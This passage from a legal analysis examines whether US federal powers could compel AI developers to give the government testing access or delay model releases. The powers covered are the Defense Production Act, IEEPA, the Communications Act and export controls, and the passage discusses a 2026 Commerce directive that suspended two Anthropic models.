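Companies had practical reasons not to sue. Morrison Foerster noted that many leading developers had already agreed to make some voluntary safety disclosures. Answering a confidential survey was also probably cheaper than suing the government over it. The states and advocacy groups that objected would have had trouble showing that a duty on AI companies injured them, as federal courts require before hearing a case. BIS also never finished the rule that would have made the duty permanent and given companies something clearer to challenge.

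After the revocation, a court would probably have dismissed a challenge to the order as moot because no live dispute remained. President Trump's decision to end the duty was a policy choice and did not establish that President Biden had exceeded his powers. A future president could issue a similar order, which would raise the same arguments again.

### Reform and renewal in Congress

The National Taxpayers Union wanted Congress to define the DPA's permitted uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations. Members of Congress have since proposed a broad revision, H.R. 7688, but it mainly concerns other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president prioritize government contracts only in declared emergencies and disasters. It lists no limit on company surveys among the main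 changes. The bill would also broaden the definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which could make it easier to justify questions about AI and biological weapons.

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defense bill with his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Much of the wider criticism is about subsidies. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have used the Act to support favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense."

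Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a law passed that November revived them until January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Service's 2026 update.

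Congress extended the DPA before its September expiration date. A draft of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) changed that date to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the funding law, H.R. 6500, on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the authorities it extended. In October the administration invoked the DPA again to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Late that month, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) described another temporary extension as possible for the programs due to expire on December 11.

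If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether the president could still collect information under section 705. The section grants that power while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter," but it is not on the Congressional Research Service's list of provisions that survive the expiry date. The government could argue that the specific two-year period controls, while a company could reply that the whole section expires, including the words that create that period. A lapse would not protect a company from prosecution for earlier violations, because section 706 preserves those prosecutions.

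## Could the Defense Production Act compel access or delay a release?

Section 705 of the DPA deals with information. To obtain the use of a model or keep one off the market, the government would more likely turn to Title I, which lets the president interfere in what companies sell and to whom. No president is known to have used Title I against an AI developer, but the defense secretary threatened to do so in February 2026.

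### What Title I allows

*Priority in contracts and orders*, 50 U.S.C. 4511, gives the president two main powers. Under the priorities power, he can require a company to perform a contract he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense before any other. To secure that priority, he can make any company he finds "capable" of the work accept the contract. Under the allocation power, he can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks defense requires.

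Agencies use the priorities power routinely. Executive Order 13603 divides Title I authority among six departments and gives Commerce whatever does not fall under food, energy, health, civil transportation or water, so AI models would probably fall to Commerce. Under Commerce's regulations, as Bullock and colleagues explain, an agency marks a contract "DO" or "DX," making it a "rated order" that takes priority over all unrated work. DX orders also take priority over DO orders. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with an AI company that was short of computing capacity, the company would have to serve the Pentagon first, though the Pentagon would still pay.

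Allocation is much rarer. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, described the allocation power's broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching," but he found that presidents have barely used the power since that war.

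Both the Trump and Biden administrations appear to have used the allocation power during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that they used it to redirect medical supplies to the domestic market. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation rule that stopped exports of certain respirators, masks and gloves until officials decided whether the country needed them. Bullock and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that no administration had used the power since the Cold War.

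That rule is probably the closest precedent for a release hold, since companies had to wait for an official decision before shipping their own goods. But it was meant to keep scarce supplies in the country, and it did not stop anyone from selling them domestically. Most other pandemic uses of Title I were intended to increase or maintain supply. Mehra thinks one of them, an order to keep meat-processing plants open, exceeded the Act because the problem was confined to one part of the food industry.

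### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Rozenshtein inferred from press reports that Hegseth had Title I in mind.

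The government does not appear to have carried out the threat. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, on February 27 President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with a DPA order, because issuing such an order would have meant treating Anthropic's models as essential to the military.

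### An existing product or a new one?

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude rather than test it, but a demand for testing access would raise the same question of what the government can make a company supply. According to Rozenshtein, the answer depends on whether the government wants an existing product on new terms or a product the company does not make.

He thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model, with the same weights and capabilities, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that no customer was offered a version without them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said neither argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the government had a slight advantage because the allocation power lets the president set conditions.

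An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because the result would look much more like a new product. The government could cite the Act's definition of "services," though, which includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts carry out their existing powers, so the government would start from a stronger position under the DPA.

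FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the DPA as allowing the government to force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The text can be read either way. A company can be "capable" of making something it has never sold, but the section does not mention new products. The DPA's use during the pandemic did not settle the question. President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce, but the company had already agreed to help make them.

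Commerce's regulations are closer to Baker's view. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed," or from a buyer that will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Bullock and colleagues add that these limits come from the regulations and do not bind a president who acts directly under the statute. But Congress has required agencies that use Title I to issue rules setting standards and procedures. An agency that ignored its own rules would give the company another ground for a lawsuit.

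### A rated order for testing access

The government would have its strongest case with a model that is already being sold. Suppose Commerce ordered a month of access to one, with enough computing capacity to run thousands of tests. The company already sells that service, so the government would only be asking to be served before other customers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* subpart, a rated order must support an approved program, so officials would have to tie the tests to one, perhaps a program to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. If the company's usage policy banned attempts to draw out dangerous information, the two sides would again dispute the terms of sale.

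An order for an unreleased model is harder to enforce. The model may have no price and no customers, so the company could refuse the order by calling the model an item not supplied. Section 700.13(c) also allows a supplier to refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which describes a model that only the developer's own staff use. The statute itself lets the president compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority." If nobody else has ordered the model, the company could argue that the government has no competing order to go ahead of. The government might answer that it needs priority over the customers using the company's computing capacity.

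These objections would be weaker if the developer had already given the model to selected customers, as companies sometimes do before a public launch. They would also be weaker against a demand for a version with safeguards removed if the developer already had one. The developer could not easily call that version a new product, as it could if it had to train one from scratch. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI by agreement, so voluntary cooperation might make a developer easier to compel later.

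The government could also try ordering the company to run the tests itself. Developers test their own models but do not usually sell testing as a service, so the ground for rejecting an order for services not performed would apply. The government would then need the broad reading that Baker rejects.

A rated order for access would not, by itself, delay a release. Many users can run the same model at once, so the developer could give federal testers their 30 days of access and still launch on the second day if it had enough computing capacity for both.

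### Allocating a model away from the public

The government would need the allocation power to stop the launch. It might allocate the model to federal testers for 30 days on the condition that nobody else receive it. Under the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to refrain from specified actions. Read alone, the statute's phrase "upon such conditions" could cover such an order.

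Section 4511(b) is the main obstacle. Congress added it in 1952 and revised it the next year to end most control over the civilian market while keeping the powers for defense production. The president may not use Title I to control the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense.
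2. The government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

A frontier model might be critical and essential to defense, but it is hard to call one scarce. The developer can copy the weights at almost no cost, and a public release would not use up the government's copy. The second finding would be harder still to make, because the developer can give the government a copy for testing without disturbing the civilian market. The government would be delaying the release because the model is dangerous, but section 4511(b) is about shortages.

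Government lawyers might argue that the limit does not apply because it mentions only a "material," and most frontier models reach the public as an online service. Congress left that wording alone when it added services to the allocation power in 1991, which gives the argument real textual support. But accepting it would let a president control the civilian market for any service without making either finding. The Act also defines materials to include products and the services that go with their use. When President Trump made the required finding for medical resources in March 2020, his order referred to materials "(including applicable services)," which suggests that the executive branch did not then sharply distinguish materials from services. The argument would be especially weak for an open-weight model, which people download and keep.

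The president's findings might be difficult to challenge. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the president's discretion. A judge might therefore be reluctant to question the evidence that a model was scarce. The judge could still decide what "scarce" means, and a definition that covered anything dangerous would remove most of the limit on the president's power.

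Bullock and colleagues describe a less direct approach, in which the government could allocate AI chips only to companies that met BIS licensing requirements, or order other companies to prioritize different work over building dangerous models. Allocating chips fits section 4511(b) better than withholding a finished model does, because chips can be scarce. It would also give officials influence over a launch, since a developer needs chips to run a model for the public. Bullock and colleagues call such a scheme "unprecedentedly aggressive" and think it unlikely.

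### What courts have decided

Existing case law supports the ordinary priorities power but offers little guidance on these newer uses. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker delivered passenger jets late during the Vietnam War because the government wanted military orders filled first. A federal appeals court held that the Act could protect the manufacturer from liability for the delays, even when officials had asked informally for priority. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court decided only that the government did not have to reimburse chemical companies for settling injury claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide they had made for the military under DPA orders.

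Neither case involved a company that refused to supply a new product, and no court appears to have applied section 4511(b) to software. Case law therefore gives some support to the conclusion that the government can require a company to fill its orders first when the product is already on sale. The doubts about unreleased models, and the stronger objections to using the Act to delay a release, are based on the text of the statute and the regulations.

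The major questions doctrine would make a hold harder to defend. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion in the DPA, but he expects courts to grow more skeptical the further a demand moves from priority access to existing products. A month of paid access to one model would probably be too minor to trigger the doctrine. A claim of general power to decide when frontier models may be released would resemble the one that failed in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which also rested on a seldom-used provision. Section 4511(b) would weaken the claim further, because Congress restricted general power over civilian distribution instead of granting it.

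Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, wrote that if Anthropic received an order, it would most likely comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, which would matter if a hold lasted only 30 days. Officials might also get what they wanted without issuing an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage." A developer worried about Title I might agree to early testing and a later launch, leaving no order for a court to review.

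## Can emergency economic powers halt a release?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), on which the 2023 order based its cloud provisions, lets the president stop a sale more directly than the DPA does, because he can prohibit a transaction without placing an order or finding a shortage. But the transaction must involve a foreign interest, and Congress has exempted most trade in information. A developer could therefore object that no foreigner had an interest in a model released only to Americans or, if it had customers abroad, that the government was restricting information.

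### How IEEPA works

The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He must then declare a national emergency over it. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and dozens remain in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

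The main emergency economic power comes from 50 U.S.C. 1702, *Presidential authorities*. It lets the president investigate, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." The president may act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise." Officials typically prohibit a class of transactions and then license the ones they approve, often with conditions, which could include passing a safety test.

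Since 2001, the president has also been able to block property during an investigation. This is the part of IEEPA that most resembles a release hold, because officials can freeze property before they finish investigating. The Treasury Department used it in December 2001 against the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the freeze stand. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned its money, but the court held that a foreign beneficial interest in the money was enough for IEEPA to apply, so the law can reach American companies whose property involves such an interest.

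The statute also lets the president demand records and sworn reports about a covered transaction before, during or after it takes place. The 2023 order's cloud provisions drew far less criticism than its reporting duty under the DPA. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to the president's greater authority over dealings with foreigners and partly to bipartisan agreement on keeping advanced AI from China.

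Under the statute, a violation carries a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

### Domestic releases and foreign users

If the president ordered an American developer to hold back for 30 days a model it planned to offer only in the United States, the government would need to show a threat from abroad. This would be fairly easy if the government feared that foreign hackers would use the model, and it could cite the existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. It would be harder if the government feared that an American would use the model to make a pathogen, or that the developer would lose control of it. Still, judges are reluctant to question a president's declaration of an emergency, so the developer could not count on winning this point.

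IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest is a more serious obstacle. An American company owns the weights, and in this example only Americans would use them. Government lawyers might point to the company's foreign shareholders, or to a copy of the model in an overseas data center. *Global Relief* supports a broad reading of "interest," but that case involved a charity raising money for use abroad. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover the domestic business of nearly every large American company, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

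The government has a better argument when the users are foreign. A subscription sold to a customer in Germany is a transaction with a foreign national, and so is a transfer of weights to a foreign buyer. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require American developers to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. They call this a "partial licensing regime" because it would not formally prevent a launch in the United States.

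An IEEPA order limited to foreign users could in practice delay a release for everyone, though the statute's protection for information could block it. IEEPA refers to foreign nationals, some of whom live in the United States, so a strict order could require a developer to check its users' citizenship as well as their location. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after an export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. A developer of an open-weight model would have even less choice, because it cannot keep a public download inside the country.

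### The informational-materials exception

IEEPA has always protected personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value." In 1988 Congress added an exception for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment, which listed publications, films, posters, records, photographs and similar items. Before then, the government had seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba.

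Congress broadened the exception in 1994 through the Free Trade in Ideas Act, after some of the gaps soon became apparent. Congress's negotiators intended the exception to have "a broad scope," according to the conference report on that law, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania quoted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). They wanted it to protect the flow of information whatever its type, format or means of transmission, and to prevent embargoes on information that the First Amendment protects.

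Under the current text of 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials." This limit applies "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission." The list of examples, which is not exhaustive, now includes compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

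Congress left some exports outside the exception. The president may still restrict material that the government controlled for export under the national security section of the Export Administration Act of 1979, or under its foreign policy section where the controls promote nonproliferation or counterterrorism. The president may also restrict material that the espionage laws protect.

Congress repealed both of those export-control sections in 2018 but did not update the reference to them in IEEPA. A company could argue that the carve-out now refers to nothing. The government could answer that, under a rule the Supreme Court described in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a reference to a specific section normally means that section as it stood when Congress wrote the reference. Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to show that the old sections would have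 covered a frontier model. The carve-out also applies only to exports, so it would not help officials stop a release inside the United States.

### The 2020 TikTok rulings

The exception's most important test involved TikTok, the video-sharing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On August 6, 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, citing the risk that China's government could obtain Americans' personal data and use the app for propaganda and censorship.

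The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) sets out the five kinds of transaction that the Commerce Department then banned:

- distributing or updating TikTok through app stores, from September 27
- hosting the service on the internet, from November 12
- providing content delivery networks, which speed up video by storing copies near users, from November 12
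- arranging internet connections for TikTok's traffic, from November 12
- using TikTok's code in other software or services in the United States, from November 12

The Commerce Department presented the bans as limits on dealings between businesses. Together they would have stopped the app from working, even though they did not forbid anyone to post or watch a video.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app store ban hours before it was due to start. Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban* quotes him comparing TikTok to a news wire, which the exception names, because both are "primarily a conduit" for informational materials. The law firm O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* reports that he also found the ban probably interfered with users' personal communications.

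In *Marland*, three people who earned money from TikTok videos sued in Pennsylvania, and Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five bans on October 30. She relied on the word "indirectly" and on the bans' practical effect, which would be to keep more than 100 million Americans from sharing videos with each other and with 600 million users abroad. She accepted that a rule does not regulate information merely by having a minor effect on it, but found the effect here "in no way tangential."

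Nichols blocked the four remaining bans on December 7 after looking at what the government was trying to regulate, whereas Beetlestone had looked at the bans' effect. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA* explains that he relied on the president's order and a Commerce memorandum to find that the bans were meant to control the flow of informational materials. He rejected the government's argument that the exception did not apply to cyber-espionage. He also found that Commerce had probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, by failing to consider alternatives, according to the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President’s TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. An agency that ordered a hold on an AI release might also have to explain why a narrower measure, such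 as blocking certain uses, would not be enough.

These rulings are useful evidence but do not bind other courts. Both judges decided only whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, and Beetlestone applied a standard that plaintiffs can meet with a less than 50 percent chance of success. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, and no appeals court ruled on whether the exception applied to the app. Congress acted against TikTok in 2024 by passing a new statute, which IEEPA's exception did not limit.

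### Model weights, chat services and outputs

No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers an AI model. The answer may depend on what the government restricts.

**Model weights.** A developer could argue that weights, which are a long list of numbers, are information in the ordinary sense, and that the statute protects information in any format. Congress added CD-ROMs to the statute in 1994, when people commonly bought software on them. The argument is strongest for an open-weight model, because posting the weights for anyone to download looks like publication.

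The government would reply that the listed items are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to. It would argue that weights are "purely functional," a phrase Bullock and colleagues use when discussing the First Amendment, because they tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them. The executive branch has also used IEEPA against software. In 2024 Commerce banned U.S. sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. That ban would have been unlawful if every computer file were informational material. But Kaspersky's software did not generate text for its users, so the ban does not establish how a court would treat a language model. Bullock and colleagues consider the status of weights uncertain, and the text of the statute does not clearly favor either side.

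When a person in France uses a chatbot hosted by an American company, the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. The company could rely on the TikTok cases to challenge an emergency order blocking the service. Under Judge Beetlestone's approach in one of those cases, blocking the service would also block the information, even if the order mentioned only "access" or "cloud services."

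The government could answer that TikTok carried videos made by other people, while a chatbot company sells a service that performs work on request. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. The government might add that a short hold on one new model would have only a tangential effect, because foreigners could keep using the company's older models. That argument would be more persuasive for a 30-day delay than for an open-ended ban.

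Much would depend on why officials wanted the delay. If they feared the model could break into computer networks by operating software on its own, they could say they were regulating an action. An order meant to stop the model from explaining how to make a pathogen would look more like the TikTok bans under Nichols's approach, since its aim would be to keep information from reaching people.

A model's outputs, such as text, images and reports, are the easiest to classify as informational materials. A chatbot's essay on chemistry looks like a publication to its reader, regardless of who or what wrote it. In a lawsuit filed on June 23, 2026, a company called Legion Legaltech argued that Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs are informational materials. The suit challenges the June directive, so the court could decide the case under export-control law without ruling on the IEEPA exception.

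The government's best reply is that a subscriber pays for answers the model has not yet written. Treasury's sanctions regulations do not apply the exception to material that is "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted this limit when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied software to Iranian companies. But the court gave weight to Treasury's interpretation of the statute. Since *Loper Bright*, a court deciding the question anew would interpret the statute for itself, and the statute does not contain the words "not fully created". A court might also doubt that Congress meant to protect a finished magazine but not a subscription to next year's issues.

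If a hosted model's outputs are protected, the government may have trouble restricting the service that delivers them, because the exception forbids indirect regulation. This is the developer's strongest argument for a hosted model. To protect the release of weights, the developer would have to persuade a court that the file itself is information or that blocking the file indirectly blocks the outputs.

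### The Supreme Court's tariff decision

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The government relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of property. It had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

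All six justices in the majority agreed that the text of IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lists nine actions that the president may take, and imposing a tax is not one of them. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The Court found no other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax, and no president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in its nearly fifty years.

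The majority divided over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that the president needed clear authorization for a power of this size and lacked that authorization. He refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, noting that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He also rejected the argument that tariffs are exempt because they affect foreign affairs, but left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to decide the case. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have read the statute more broadly.

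The decision does not settle whether IEEPA could authorize a release hold. A hold is not a tax, and IEEPA mentions the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. Justice Gorsuch observed that the statute allows restrictions harsher than tariffs, including stopping imports altogether. An order barring a company from selling a model to foreign customers would therefore have firmer support in the text than the tariffs did, although the informational-materials exception could still bar it.

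The decision helps a developer planning a domestic release. The Court described IEEPA's powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." An American company serving American customers fits neither description. No president appears to have used IEEPA to keep an American company's new product from the American public, and the Court treated a similar lack of precedent as evidence against the tariffs. If the government claimed a general power to decide when frontier models may be released, at least three justices would probably want clearer authorization than a reference to property in which foreigners have an interest.

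The other justices are harder to predict. The Regulatory Review describes the major questions doctrine as "more tenuous" after the case. But a developer challenging a domestic hold might not need the doctrine, because it could use Justice Kagan's approach and argue that the statute's ordinary meaning does not cover the transaction.

### Executive Order 13873 and the Communications Act

A president might try to avoid declaring a new emergency by relying on Executive Order 13873. In that order, President Trump declared an emergency in May 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The TikTok and Kaspersky bans both rested on this emergency.

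The order suits foreign products entering the American market much better than American ones. It focuses on imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The government could try to use it against a Chinese company's model, although the TikTok rulings would give the company a defense. To use it against an American developer, officials would have to find that a foreign adversary had some role in the technology, which is different from the possibility that an adversary might later misuse the model.

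Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older emergency power, lets the president shut down radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a war or national emergency. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a specified range of frequencies and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress wanted the president to be able to switch off signals that could guide enemy aircraft.

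Bullock and colleagues explain that this definition, read literally, might cover many modern computers. But some data centers send and receive their data through fiber-optic cable and might fall outside it. Section 606(d) covers wire communication but requires a state or threat of war. Both provisions are also badly suited to delaying a release, because they let the president close or take over equipment, not decide which software a company may offer. Closing a data center to stop one new model would also cut off everyone using the older models there. Bullock and colleagues call the use of section 606(c) for AI "completely unprecedented" and think it unlikely.

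*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) dismisses both IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for a mandatory federal review of AI models, arguing that using either against American companies would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject. The article does not develop this argument, but the texts of the two statutes support it for a domestic release. It dismisses IEEPA too quickly for sales abroad, where the president's basic power is clear and the dispute would be about the exception for information.

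## Can export controls halt a release?

Export controls are the only federal power the government is known to have used to take an American company's frontier model off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, before any court ruled on whether they were lawful.

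### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the launch, the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups to red-team the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had also explicitly approved the release. Both accounts come from the company, but if they are accurate, voluntary testing did not protect it from a later order.

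According to the same source, officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and told it to withdraw both models. The government had learned of a report that researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could give either model to any foreign national, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

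Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex and to the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. Export controls still applied to Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time." On June 30 he withdrew the restrictions on both models after what he called an evaluation of their "diversion risks." Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his statement. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

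Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm analysis, reports that Lutnick's June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on "protocols and standards" for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments expressly requires Anthropic to run a particular test or hand over a model. The protocols might include such a duty, but their terms are not public.

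In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised more, offering government evaluators "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The evaluators could test the models and the safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and computing power. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

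Government testing was therefore part of how the dispute ended, and Anthropic agreed to more of it. Commerce did not publicly make testing a condition of lifting the controls, but this may matter little in practice because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### How one letter can create a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover most things made in the United States, but most exports need no license. When an export does need one, it is usually because the item is on a control list or because of who will receive it and how they will use it.

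An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. It takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a regulation, and it can cover items that are not on any list. In August 2022, BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia without a license, and that October it published a general rule on such chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers and often come before broader public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic, however, named no buyers and covered every foreign national.

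One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). The regulation, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is part of a set of controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in 2021 to keep American products away from foreign military intelligence agencies. Paragraph (a) applies when an exporter knows that an item is meant for a military-intelligence use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a license even without that knowledge if it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion.

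A ban on users in Canada and Germany is hard to fit into a regulation about military intelligence in China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS factual grounds to fear diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent."

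Commerce could answer that a narrower rule would be easy to evade. The R Street Institute points out that a user can disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network, and that an American can forward a model's answers to a foreigner. The institute uses these facts to argue that export controls do not suit online services, but they also help explain why officials might want a control that covers more than a few countries. The same reasoning, however, would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service. The phrase "specific exports" in paragraph (b) suggests something narrower.

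### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick also relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person" that an export needs a license. On its face, the provision fits a letter to one developer much better than the military-intelligence rule does, and it is not limited to a few countries.

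The difficulty is that the government must identify a technology through an interagency process, including a period for public comment, before Commerce can control it under the section. In a June 18 letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis he could skip it.

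BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified to a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). His answer may be enough for a letter under section 744.22(b), but it does not explain when or how the government identified Anthropic's models as an emerging technology. In November 2018, Commerce asked for public comment on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence. Government lawyers might cite that request, but asking whether a broad field contains technologies worth controlling does not identify one.

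Even if Commerce had followed every step, it would still have needed an export to control.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

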